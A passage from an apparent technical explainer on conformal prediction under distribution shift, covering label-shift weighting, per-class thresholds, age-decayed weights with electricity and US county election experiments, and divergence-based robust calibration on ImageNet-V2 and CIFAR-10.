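The equations hold because the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same under label shift. Only the mix of classes changes, and multiplying column j by w(j) converts the old mix into the new one.

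Suppose there are two classes, equally common in the calibration distribution, and the classifier is right 90% of the time in each. If class 1 has frequency q in the new data, the classifier predicts it at a rate of

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

If it predicts class 1 for 26% of the new inputs, then q = (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 = 20%. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for class 1 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for class 2.

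Dividing by 0.8 also magnifies any error in the predicted rate, so an error of 0.02 changes the estimate of q by 0.025. A classifier with 60% accuracy predicts class 1 at a rate of 0.4 + 0.2q, so the same error changes the estimate by 0.1. An error of 0.02 is normal with 500 unlabelled inputs, because the standard deviation of the predicted rate is then about 0.02 for either classifier.

Lei and Candès's argument about wrong weights also applies to class frequencies, provided the user estimates the weights on data separate from the calibration data. With two classes, coverage can fall by at most the error in q, which is 2.5 points for the better classifier and 10 for the worse one. As before, the actual loss is usually much smaller.

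The confusion matrix also contains estimation error. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimated it from about 700 labelled wines, of which only about 70 would have had grade 5, so the largest weight depends on error rates from the smallest group.

The method fails if the confusion matrix has no inverse. For example, a classifier that guesses between two classes by tossing a coin predicts each half the time, whatever the true frequencies. The method also can't handle a class that is missing from the calibration distribution. Sampling error can produce impossible frequencies. If the classifier with 90% accuracy predicts class 1 for only 8% of the new inputs, the equation gives a frequency of −2.5%, which the user would have to replace with zero.

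Podkopaev and Ramdas used one of several variants, which averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions. A maximum likelihood method often performs better in practice, but its theory requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate, which is hard to guarantee.

Such weights also help when the answer is a number. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage when the distribution of a molecular property changed. Weights from black-box shift estimation, from a regularised version of it and from maximum likelihood all restored the coverage. However, in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all the methods they tested on molecules lost some coverage under a stronger shift. They attribute the loss to the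 weights, which they had to estimate from predicted labels.

### Accurate weights and unstable thresholds

With more data, black-box shift estimation converges to the true weights. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the threshold may still not converge to its true value, because a small change in the weights can make a quantile jump.

They illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads with a probability of exactly 10%. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, so the 90% quantile is 0. But in about half of all samples, however large, the share of heads is slightly above 10%, and the estimated quantile is 1.

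The same can happen to a weighted threshold. Suppose that with the true weights the running total reaches exactly 90% at a score of 0.80, and the next score is 0.95. Estimated weights might put the total at 90.01%, which gives a threshold of 0.80, or at 89.99%, which gives 0.95. More data would make the error smaller, but the estimated total could still fall on either side of 90%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore assume that there is no such jump when they prove that coverage reaches the target in the limit. They expect this to be true in practice, and their experiments support it. Even if there is a jump, sufficiently accurate weights can only move the threshold up, because the running total is strictly under 90% below the true threshold. A higher threshold makes the sets larger than necessary but doesn't reduce coverage.

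A bigger limitation is that this guarantee doesn't hold for any particular sample size. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee by replacing the single estimate with a confidence region, a set of plausible weights that contains the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. The prediction set has to include every class that any of the plausible weights would include. The region can miss the true weights with probability up to δ, and the conformal step can fail with probability up to α, so coverage is at least 1 − α − δ. The errors add up in the same way for Jonkers and Ziegel's ranges for covariate-shift weights, but those ranges are valid only in large samples.

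### A separate threshold for each class

Label-conditional calibration uses no weights. The user groups the calibration points by true class and computes an ordinary conformal threshold within each class. The prediction set contains every class whose score is at most the threshold for that class.

Under label shift, a new wine of grade 5 is exchangeable with the calibration wines of grade 5, so the method covers at least 90% of new grade 5 wines on average. The same is true of every other grade, and therefore of any mixture of grades. The guarantee holds at any sample size, and the user needs neither unlabelled data nor an estimate of the new frequencies. The user can also choose a different coverage level for each class, such as 99% for a dangerous disease and 90% for a harmless one.

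One drawback is that each threshold depends on fewer points. With 10 calibration wines of grade 5, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, and coverage for that grade has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 8 wines, the threshold would be infinite, and every prediction set would include grade 5. A problem with 1,000 classes needs at least 9,000 calibration points to make every threshold finite, and about 99,000 to reduce the standard deviation of coverage within each class to 3 percentage points.

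The other drawback is larger prediction sets, especially when classes overlap. Requiring 90% coverage for a rare, difficult class means including it in many sets where it is wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas measured set sizes in 1,000 simulations with three overlapping classes. With about 350 calibration points and no shift, label-conditional sets were larger than ordinary ones. After a shift, they were about the same size as the sets from the weighted method. With only about 100 calibration points, they were larger again.

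Label-conditional calibration therefore looks like the better choice when there are only a few classes and each has plenty of calibration data, because it gives a stronger guarantee and can fail in fewer ways. Weighting is more useful when there are many classes and some have only a handful of labelled examples.

### When the inputs within each class change too

Both methods assume that each class looks the same as before. The sketches in Sharma and Dutta's study broke this assumption, and separate thresholds for each class, computed from photographs, left the worst class with no coverage. Han and colleagues measured how well such thresholds work under several other shifts. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a single threshold, and the figure after it is for a separate threshold per class. All thresholds were computed from the old data. "Weakest tenth" means the average coverage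 of the tenth of classes with the lowest coverage.

| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88% → 88% | 74% → 81% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
| Human actions, new data set and sensor | 5 | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Photographs with added noise | 100 | 84% → 82% | 56% → 71% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% → 97% | 82% → 89% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
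| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% → 95% | 87% → 78% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

Separate thresholds helped the weakest classes in three cases, made no difference to them for the new sensor, and hurt them for sketches, where the prediction sets also became almost three times as large. These outcomes could not have been predicted from the old thresholds.

Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a tenth of the new wines are familiar wines of grade 7, and another tenth come from an unfamiliar region, with measurements that give grade 7 a very high score. The measurements could be the same whether none or all of the unfamiliar wines deserve a 7, so no method can tell which is true without new labels.

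If all the unfamiliar wines are grade 7, they make up half of that grade. To reach 90% coverage for the grade, even a method that covers every familiar wine must then include grade 7 in the sets of at least 80% of the unfamiliar ones, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. If none of the unfamiliar wines is grade 7, all those inclusions are unnecessary, so a method that reaches 90% coverage in both cases has larger sets than it needs in the second case.

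This argument allows for any change in the relation between inputs and classes. It does not apply if the user has good reason to assume label shift or covariate shift.

### How many new labels are enough

Han and colleagues label some new points from every class and compute the thresholds from those. They want 95% confidence that all the thresholds give at least 90% coverage at once, which is stricter than 90% coverage on average over calibration sets.

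The highest of m scores from a class falls below that class's true 90% quantile with probability 0.9ᵐ. The highest score is a safe threshold only if this probability is very small, and Han and colleagues allow at most 0.05/(2K) for each of K classes. With 60 classes the limit is about 0.00042, so each class needs at least 74 labels, or 4,440 in total. The three wine grades would need at least 46 labels each. If a class has fewer labels, its threshold is infinite. The guarantee still holds, but every prediction set includes that class.

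These numbers only make the thresholds finite. For the thresholds to be accurate, the number of labels per class has to grow with log K and with the inverse square of the allowed error. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many labels, while going from 60 classes to 600 takes only about 30% more labels per class.

Finding enough examples of rare classes takes many labels if the user can't choose which class to sample. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels for a finite threshold. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 345 × 91 = 31,395 points at random still left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

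Thresholds set from a few new labels can also perform worse than thresholds set from many old ones. On the human actions, per-class thresholds from the old data gave the weakest tenth of classes 79% coverage in the split that Han and colleagues used for this test. Ordinary per-class thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave 76%, and they needed about 42 per class, or 2,520 in total, to do better than the old thresholds. Using all the available new labels raised coverage to only 84%, partly because selecting the classes with the lowest measured coverage in a finite test set makes their coverage look lower than it is. With the 95% confidence guarantee, sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class thresholds at 79 labels per class, and still 2.25 times as large at 149.

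Users who only want 90% coverage overall need far fewer labels. They can recalibrate a single threshold on a hundred or so labelled points from the test distribution, and the usual guarantee then holds whatever the shift was. But the failures may be concentrated in one part of the data. For example, if a classifier is right on the 90% of cases that resemble its training data and wrong on the rest, sets that contain only its top class have 90% coverage but miss every unfamiliar case.

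Audited conformal prediction is designed to find these cases. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, divide the new labelled points into two parts. They train an audit model on one part to predict whether the old classifier is right about a given input, and they calibrate on the other. With two classes, if the classifier predicts a tumour and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.7 for a tumour and 0.3 for no tumour. Ordinary split conformal prediction then uses these in place of the classifier's probabilities.

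Zhou and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue. The classifier was trained at one hospital, and a tenth of the images in the new data came from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 new labels. All methods reached 90% coverage overall, but ordinary sets covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable. The audit model raised coverage on those images while keeping the sets about as small on average as the ordinary ones. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave needlessly large sets.

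A second version of the method uses Gibbs, Cherian and Candès's thresholds, which vary with the input, to guarantee coverage separately for inputs with high and low audit scores. Neither version guarantees coverage for each class. Both depend on a good audit model, which is hard to train from very few labels, especially since some must be kept for calibration.

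## Electricity transfers and a US election: bounding the loss when the shift is unknown

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift require the user to know the kind of shift, and recalibration requires new labels. Often the user has neither and knows only that recent data are a better guide than old data. The method in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) in this case gives recent data more weight. The paper also proves a bound on the coverage gap that holds for any shift and any dependence between data points, without the mixing conditions that time-series results often require.

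### Weights that depend on age

The user gives each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before looking at the data, and the new point gets a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives the shares

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

The threshold is the weighted quantile from the airfoil section, with the new point's share of the weight again placed at infinity. But a point's weight now depends on its position in the sequence instead of its likelihood ratio.

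For data in time order, a natural choice of weight is ρ to the power of a point's age, with ρ slightly below 1. If ρ = 0.99, the latest calibration point has a weight of 0.99, the hundredth most recent 0.37 and the five-hundredth 0.007.

Suppose traffic is getting heavier, and the delivery company's last nine trips had errors of 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 minutes, in that order. At a target of 80%, the ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest error, 8 minutes. With ρ = 0.9, the weights run from 0.90 for the latest trip down to 0.39 for the oldest, and the total including the new trip is 6.51. The eight oldest trips have 4.61/6.51 = 71% of the weight, which is below the 80% target, so the threshold rises to 9 minutes.

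Faster decay reduces the effective sample size, which for a long history is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or 199 for ρ = 0.99. The new point's share of the total weight is always more than 1 − ρ, so at a 90% coverage target every interval is infinite when ρ is 0.9 or less.

### The swap argument

Write S for the sequence of scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁, and Sⁱ for the same sequence after calibration point i and the new point trade places. Then

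coverage gap ≤ w̃₁ × d(S, S¹) + … + w̃ₙ × d(S, Sⁿ),

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sequences. It is small when the scores give little indication of whether the trade has taken place.

The proof swaps the new score with the score at a random position K, where K = i with probability w̃ᵢ. Each w̃ᵢ stays with position i when the scores are swapped.

1. Call a position strange if its score is above the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of the whole sequence. By the definition of a quantile, the strange positions have a total share of at most α in any sequence.
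2. Suppose the prediction set misses the true answer, so the new score is above the threshold. That threshold put the new point's share at infinity. After the swap, this share belongs to an ordinary score, and no calibration point weighs more than the new point, so the quantile can only fall. Position K, which now has the new score, is therefore strange.
3. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum over all i of w̃ᵢ × the probability that position i is strange in Sⁱ.
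4. **Replacing Sⁱ with S changes each of these probabilities by at most d(S, Sⁱ).**
5. After the replacement, the sum is the expected share of the strange positions in S, which is at most α by step 1.

If the data are exchangeable, every distance in the bold line is zero, so even badly chosen weights do not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that likelihood-ratio weights lack this protection when there is no shift.

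Step 3 requires K to be independent of the data, so the user has to fix the weights in advance. A company that tried several values of ρ on its calibration data and kept the best one could not rely on the bound in this form.

When no scores tie, coverage also exceeds the target by less than the new point's share plus the same sum of distances. With ρ = 0.99 and a long exchangeable history, coverage is therefore between 90% and 91%.

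For independent points, the distance between the sequences depends on just two of them. If dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of point i and that of the new point, then

d(S, Sⁱ) ≤ 2dᵢ − dᵢ².

This is because the swap moves two scores. If we pair random draws from the two distributions so that they match as often as possible, the draws at each position match with probability 1 − dᵢ, and those at both positions match with probability (1 − dᵢ)². So if the distance between the points is 0.1, the distance between the sequences is at most 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

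This step can nearly double the bound. In the first section, raising the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 1.5 reduced coverage by 17 points, and the simple bound for a single calibration distribution was 19 points. The swap bound is 34 points, but it allows every calibration point to have a different distribution.

The loss of coverage can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads alternates between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. When ε is small, swapping two tosses is hard to notice, so ordinary conformal prediction keeps coverage of at least 1 − α − 4ε. For a 90% target and ε = 0.01, that is 86%, although the alternating pattern would be unmistakable over 100,000 pairs of tosses.

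### Why scores give a tighter bound than raw data

The bound also holds when whole data points replace the scores. That version is easier to interpret but can be much larger, as in the example of the date stamp on the photographs.

Barber and colleagues work out a case with dependent inputs, which form a time series. The response is a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise. After a least squares fit, the residuals depend on the noise and only weakly on the inputs. With a fixed number of input variables, the distance between the swapped and unswapped residuals shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

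The distance between the raw sequences does not shrink as the user collects more data. Suppose there is one input variable, and each value is half the previous value plus fresh noise. Swapping the latest value with one from long ago puts a value next to unrelated neighbours. By Barber and colleagues' formula, the distance is at least 0.12.

### Gradual drift and sudden changes

To get a number from the bound, the user has to assume something about the shift. For gradual drift, suppose the points are independent and the distance from the new point's distribution grows by at most ε per step. A point of age j contributes at most 2εj, and the weighted average age is below 1/(1 − ρ), so

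coverage gap ≤ 2ε/(1 − ρ).

For a sudden change, suppose the last k calibration points have the same distribution as the new one and everything earlier could be completely different. Only the earlier points contribute, and their total share is at most ρᵏ, so

coverage gap ≤ ρᵏ.

The table gives both bounds for three values of ρ and a long history. The standard deviation of coverage comes from applying the Beta formula to the effective sample size.

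| | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 39 | 199 | 399 |
| Standard deviation of coverage | 4.7 points | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Bound for drift, ε = 0.001 | 4 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Bound 100 points after a change | 0.6 points | 37 points | 61 points |
| Bound 300 points after a change | 0 points | 5 points | 22 points |

With ρ = 0.99, the guaranteed coverage is only 53% after 100 new points and 85% after 300. The actual loss is usually far smaller. In the worst case, all the old errors are tiny, so the old points, which hold 37% of the weight after 100 new points, all lie below the threshold. To reach 90% in total, the threshold must still cover (90 − 37)/63 = 84% of the scores from after the change.

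Barber and colleagues prove a second bound for independent points and an algorithm that ignores their order. If contaminated points have a share c of the calibration weight and the rest follow the test distribution, the prediction set misses the true value with probability at most α/(1 − c). With a 90% target, this guarantees coverage of about 84% for c = 0.37 and 89.5% for c = 0.05. The advantage over the swap bound is larger at strict targets. If 5% of equally weighted calibration points are corrupt and the target is 99%, the second bound guarantees at least 98.9% coverage, whereas the swap bound allows a loss of almost 10 points.

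The second bound is much less useful for gradual drift. Suppose the company's errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation grows by 0.2% with each delivery, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.001. Very large errors are then so much rarer in the older data that every old point counts as fully contaminated, and the bound guarantees nothing.

The swap bound holds here but is loose. At ρ = 0.99, it allows a coverage loss of about 20 points, while the actual loss is about 6. The decaying weights are still well worth using because they give 84% coverage, while equal weights on the last 1,000 deliveries would give about 58%.

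### Letting the model favour recent data

Fitting the model mainly to recent data would also help after a change, because weighting the scores does not improve the model's predictions.

Split conformal prediction already allows the model fit to give the newest points more weight, because the model is fitted to separate data. Full conformal prediction refits the model to all the data plus the new point with a candidate answer. If that fit gives the newest points more weight, it follows the new point more closely than the others, and the new point's error is no longer comparable with theirs, even when the data are exchangeable.

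Barber and colleagues solve this by carrying out the swap from the proof. Before fitting, the user draws a position K with probabilities w̃ᵢ and exchanges the ages of point K and the new point. The model then treats point K as the newest and the new point as having arrived at K's time. The same coverage bound holds.

With ρ = 0.99 and a long history, there is a 63% chance that K is one of the last 100 points. A single exchange among hundreds of points usually has little effect on the fit, but Barber and colleagues warn that it could badly hurt a model that predicts each value mainly from the one before. Shuffling all the ages would also make the errors comparable, but the model could then no longer distinguish old data from new.

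A version for the jackknife+ has the same sum of distances in its bound, subtracted from 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α.

### Simulated changes and Australian electricity

Barber and colleagues tested three versions of full conformal prediction, all with linear regression and a 90% coverage target. The first uses no weights, the second weights each score by 0.99 to the power of its age, and the third also uses these weights to fit the regression.

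They simulated 2,000 points in sequence and, from the 101st onwards, predicted each one from those before it. The value to be predicted was a linear function of four inputs plus noise. In one setting, the coefficients changed abruptly after 500 and 1,500 points, and in another they drifted steadily from the first set of values to the last. The table gives average coverage over 200 repetitions, with the average interval width in brackets.

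| Method | No shift | Two sudden changes | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 90.0% (3.31) | 83.5% (5.99) | 83.8% (3.73) |
| Weighted scores | 90.7% (3.39) | 88.4% (6.83) | 88.8% (4.29) |
| Weighted scores and model | 90.7% (3.42) | 90.6% (4.13) | 90.7% (3.45) |

The 90.7% coverage without a shift is within the theoretical range of 90% to 91%. In the run with two changes, the ρᵏ bound on coverage loss averages about 10 points over the whole run, while the method that weights only the scores lost 1.6 points.

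Weighting the scores restored most of the coverage by widening the intervals, and weighting the model made them much narrower again. For a while after each sudden change, the third method's coverage was above 90%, because the regression had already adapted to the new coefficients but the threshold still reflected large errors from before the change.

The electricity data come from New South Wales and Victoria, with a record every half hour over two and a half years in the late 1990s. The task is to predict how much electricity the two states transfer between them, given the price and demand in each. Barber and colleagues kept only the 3,444 points from 9 a.m. to noon, to remove the daily cycle. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the points in random order, which makes them exchangeable.

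| Method | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.9% (0.639) |
| Weighted scores | 89.0% (0.606) | 90.8% (0.652) |
| Weighted scores and model | 89.3% (0.527) | 90.8% (0.663) |

The control shows that the loss came from the order of the data. Without weights, coverage was well below target for a long stretch in the middle of the period, when transfers were noisier, and then recovered. The 85.2% average therefore understates how unreliable the intervals were during that stretch.

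Barber and colleagues kept ρ at 0.99, as in the simulations, so the good result does not come from tuning ρ to the electricity data. The third method had the best coverage and the narrowest intervals on the original data. On the shuffled data, where old points are as informative as new ones, its intervals were the widest, but only 4% wider than those without weights.

### Forecasting an election from the Eastern counties

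The weights don't have to depend on time. On election night, some counties report their results early, and forecasters use these to predict the rest. The early counties are not a random sample, because reporting time depends on a county's time zone, size and other factors.

To imitate this, Barber and colleagues used the 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the 2020 presidential vote in the other 1,957. They predicted the relative change in the number of Democratic votes since 2016 from data on ethnicity, age, sex, income and education.

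For each new county, they gave every Eastern county the weight

w = exp(−γ × the difference between the two counties' 2016 demographics).

γ is chosen to make the effective sample size 100. The weights depend only on 2016 data, so they count as fixed when the 2020 results come in. They are based on the assumption that counties with similar demographics in 2016 are approximately exchangeable in 2020. Likelihood-ratio weights would instead require an estimate of how much more common each kind of county is outside the Eastern time zone.

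| Method | Linear regression | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Weighted scores | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Weighted scores and model | 84.0% | 83.5% |

For quantile regression, Barber and colleagues used the percentile-based score described earlier, from Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019). Quantile regression did better than linear regression without weights, but the two did about equally well with weights.

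The weights recovered more than half of the lost coverage with linear regression and slightly less than half with quantile regression, but at least 6 points were still missing. By the Beta formula, an effective sample size of 100 gives a standard deviation of 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely explanation is that demographics do not capture every political difference between the East and the rest of the country. The experiment uses a single split of the counties, so it does not directly measure how much these results would vary from one split to another.

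### Measuring the distance from data

Nobody can compute the bound, because it depends on the distributions of whole sequences and the user sees only one sequence. Barber and colleagues accept that the guarantee is meaningless when the distances are large, but they argue that a rough idea of the shift, such as knowing that it is gradual, is enough to choose sensible weights. They say it is an open question whether the data can reveal a large coverage gap.

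One response is to replace total variation with a distance that is easier to estimate. Total variation depends on every possible event, so two samples of continuous scores look completely different just because they share no values. Coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most q", as does the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the supply-chain study.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for the ordinary unweighted threshold. If all scores are independent and continuous, and the calibration scores share one distribution, the coverage gap is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the calibration and test score distributions. When the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 1.5, this bound is 19 percentage points, compared with 34 for the swap bound.

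In their most striking example, calibration score i always equals (i − ½)/m, where m is the number of calibration points, and the new score is uniform between 0 and 1. A uniform variable almost never equals any particular value, so every total variation distance is 1 and the swap bound is useless. But the calibration scores are evenly spread over the same range as the new one. Paul and Kuchibhotla use the average of their distributions to show that a slightly raised threshold loses at most 3/(2m) in coverage, or 0.15 percentage points for m = 1,000. The raised threshold is the 935th smallest score instead of the 901st, so in this example it covers about 93%.

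They describe their bounds as generally tighter, but this isn't always so. The version for the ordinary threshold with differing distributions includes a sum of squared distances that can grow with m. If each of 1,000 calibration scores is 0.1 from the new one by either measure, all in the same direction, that bound exceeds 100 points, while the swap bound is about 20. For dependent scores, Paul and Kuchibhotla tighten the unweighted swap bound by comparing the sequence with the average of all its swapped versions, but the resulting bound depends on total variation again.

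With 500 labelled examples from a fixed test distribution and plenty of calibration data, one could estimate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to within about 6 percentage points with 95% confidence. But someone with those labels could use them to recalibrate instead. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical use of such corrected guarantees in conformal prediction debatable.

Correia and Louizos use optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. They bound the total coverage gap, which is the size of the change in coverage averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%. It is at most

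the highest density of the calibration scores × the area between the two cumulative curves,

where a cumulative curve gives the share of scores below each value. The area equals the average distance that scores have to move, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. Both factors can be estimated from samples.

For the errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest density is 0.80 and the area is 0.40, so the bound is 32 points. The actual total gap is 12.6 points. Weighting the area by the density at each score gives a tighter bound, which is exact in this example. An average over targets does not limit the loss at any one of them, and the gap at the 90% target is 17 points.

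Computing the test curve still requires labels. Without them, Correia and Louizos use the limits from the first section. The test curve must lie between the curve for the smallest score each input could have and the curve for the largest. If 90% of calibration scores lie below some value, and between 60% and 80% of test scores lie below it, the two curves differ there by at most 30 percentage points. Adding up these largest differences across all values gives a bound from unlabelled test data.

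An optimiser chooses weights for the calibration points that make this bound as small as possible. Correia and Louizos also tried a second pair of curves. One uses labels drawn from the model's probabilities, as if these were correct, and the other uses labels drawn at random, as if the model's predictions were uninformative. The true curve usually lies between the two, but this is not guaranteed.

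They tested both pairs with 300 labelled calibration images and 300 new unlabelled images. The table gives coverage, with the average set size in brackets. The corrupted images are ImageNet photographs, each belonging to one of 1,000 classes.

| Method | Wildlife camera traps | Corruption level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
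| Estimated likelihood ratios | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Weights from smallest and largest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
| Weights from model and random labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Best possible threshold | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

In most cases, the learned weights came much closer to the target than estimated likelihood ratios did, although the learned weights have no coverage guarantee. They also worked when class frequencies changed. At level 5, Kasa and colleagues' entropy adjustment reached 86.1% when only the images changed. When the class frequencies changed too, it reached 31.2%, while the weights from model and random labels reached 84.5%.

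Restoring coverage does not make a failing classifier useful. At level 5, even the best threshold leaves 339 of the 1,000 classes in each set. Under milder shifts the learned weights can overcorrect, and at level 1 the sets from model and random labels were nearly three times as large as necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that with little or no shift, the weights can make coverage worse than using no weights, so they advise checking for a shift first.

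## Re-collected image test sets: coverage for every distribution near the calibration data

The bounds in the previous section limit how far coverage can fall under a shift of a given size. With such a bound, a user can also choose how large a shift to allow for and enlarge the prediction sets until coverage is high enough under even the worst shift of that size. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops a method of this kind for any mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. The method requires a limit on how far the test distribution can be from the calibration distribution, but no data from the test distribution.

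Their main test uses ImageNet-V2 and a similar re-collection of CIFAR-10, another standard image dataset. Recht and colleagues built both test sets in 2019 and found that classifiers made 50% to 100% more errors on the new images.

### Measuring the size of a shift

The method measures a shift with an f-divergence. Let w be the likelihood ratio of a point, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution. If the test and calibration distributions are identical, w is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero.

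Each choice of f gives a different measure. The last column shows the result for the delivery company when long trips rise from 10% to 50% of its orders, so w is 5 for long trips and 0.56 for short ones.

| Divergence | f(w) | Size of the delivery shift |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of w − 1 | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | 1.78 |
| Kullback–Leibler | w log w | 0.51 |

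For chi-squared, the calculation is 0.1 × (5 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.56 − 1)² = 1.78.

The user picks a divergence and a radius ρ, and the method maintains coverage for every test distribution within ρ of the calibration distribution. Converting data to scores never increases the f-divergence between two distributions, so a limit on the shift in the data also limits the shift in the scores.

### The worst coverage within the radius

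Suppose a threshold covers a share β of the calibration distribution. We can derive its lowest possible coverage under any test distribution within the radius in four steps.

1. Let z be the coverage under the test distribution. Scores below the threshold are then z/β times as common as before, on average, and scores above it are (1 − z)/(1 − β) times as common.
2. Because f is convex, the divergence is smallest when the likelihood ratio is constant within each of these two groups.
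3. The smallest divergence that can produce coverage z is therefore β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).
4. **The worst-case coverage g(β) is the smallest z for which this expression is at most ρ.**

The function g does not depend on the model, the score or the calibration distribution. The user finds the smallest β for which g(β) is at least 1 − α, then runs ordinary split conformal prediction with β as the target coverage. This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at any sample size, as long as the shift is within the radius. The threshold's actual coverage varies from one calibration set to the next, but because g is convex, this variation cannot lower the average coverage below g(β).

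For total variation with radius ε, the expression in step 3 is the absolute difference between z and β, so

g(β) = max(0, β − ε).

With a 90% target and ε = 0.05, the user calibrates at 95%. For the 19 deliveries in the first section, the threshold becomes the largest error instead of the second largest. If ε is 0.1 or more, the user must calibrate at 100% or above, so every prediction set contains every possible answer. Under total variation, a share ε of the new points can have arbitrarily large scores, which no finite threshold can cover.

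*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula. Cauchois and colleagues' theory requires f to grow faster than w, which excludes total variation. The requirement rules out test distributions that produce scores the calibration distribution cannot produce.

For chi-squared, the expression in step 3 is (z − β)²/(β(1 − β)), so

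g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.05 and β = 0.95, the worst-case coverage is 0.95 − √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.901, so calibrating at 95% again guarantees about 90%. (Cauchois and colleagues print the formula with 2ρ instead of ρ, which is correct if f is half of (w − 1)². Anyone who takes a radius from software should check which definition it uses.)

### How much depends on the divergence

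In the first section's example, the standard deviation of normally distributed errors rose from 1 to 1.5, and coverage fell from 90% to 73%. The table shows what a user would have to do to allow for exactly that much shift.

| Divergence | Size of the shift | Calibration level for a 90% guarantee | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.19 | none is high enough | infinite |
| Chi-squared | infinite | none is high enough | infinite |
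| Kullback–Leibler | 0.22 | 99.55% | 2.84 |

The chi-squared divergence is infinite because it squares the likelihood ratio, which grows very quickly for large errors. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the threshold of 2.84 gives 94% coverage. A threshold of 2.47 would have been enough for 90%, so the intervals are 15% wider than this shift requires. The extra width is needed because other shifts with the same divergence are worse.

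### Results on the new images

Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 70% of each original collection and calibrated on the other 30%. The score was the negative logarithm of the class's probability. They repeated this for 20 random splits.

| New test set | Images | Target | Ordinary coverage | Smallest chi-squared shift that explains the loss | Calibration level for that radius |
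|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 95% | 88% | 0.10 | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 90% | 80% | 0.11 | 96.3% |

The last two columns follow from the chi-squared formula. For example, a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% requires a divergence of at least 0.1²/(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.11. The 80% is close to the 81% that Kasa and Taylor found for six classifiers on ImageNet-V2.

The robust method gave higher coverage than the ordinary one on both new test sets and on a new set of 50,000 handwritten digits. Cauchois and colleagues plotted these results without giving numbers and described the robust method's prediction sets as not substantially larger than the ordinary ones.

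That description may be too favorable for ImageNet-V2. With this score, the robust method lowers the probability cut-off for including a class by the same amount for every image. Kasa and colleagues' entropy adjustment does the same, and restoring coverage on ImageNet-V2 with it tripled the average set size. The size of the increase depends on the classifier, but a method that only moves this cut-off cannot avoid an increase.

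Cauchois and colleagues also tested nine regression data sets, including the airfoil data. They created covariate shifts of various strengths by tilting the test inputs along the direction in which they vary most. They used a 95% target and a chi-squared radius of 0.01, which means calibrating at about 97%. Average coverage was above the target on five data sets where the ordinary method had fallen short. Coverage did not recover on all the others, where most shifts were well outside the radius.

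The airfoil shift, with a divergence of 3.65, was also far outside the set of distributions for which coverage is guaranteed. In the worst case, a shift of that size could have reduced coverage to below 65%, but it did not, because the tilt changed the inputs much more than it changed the scores.

### Estimating the radius

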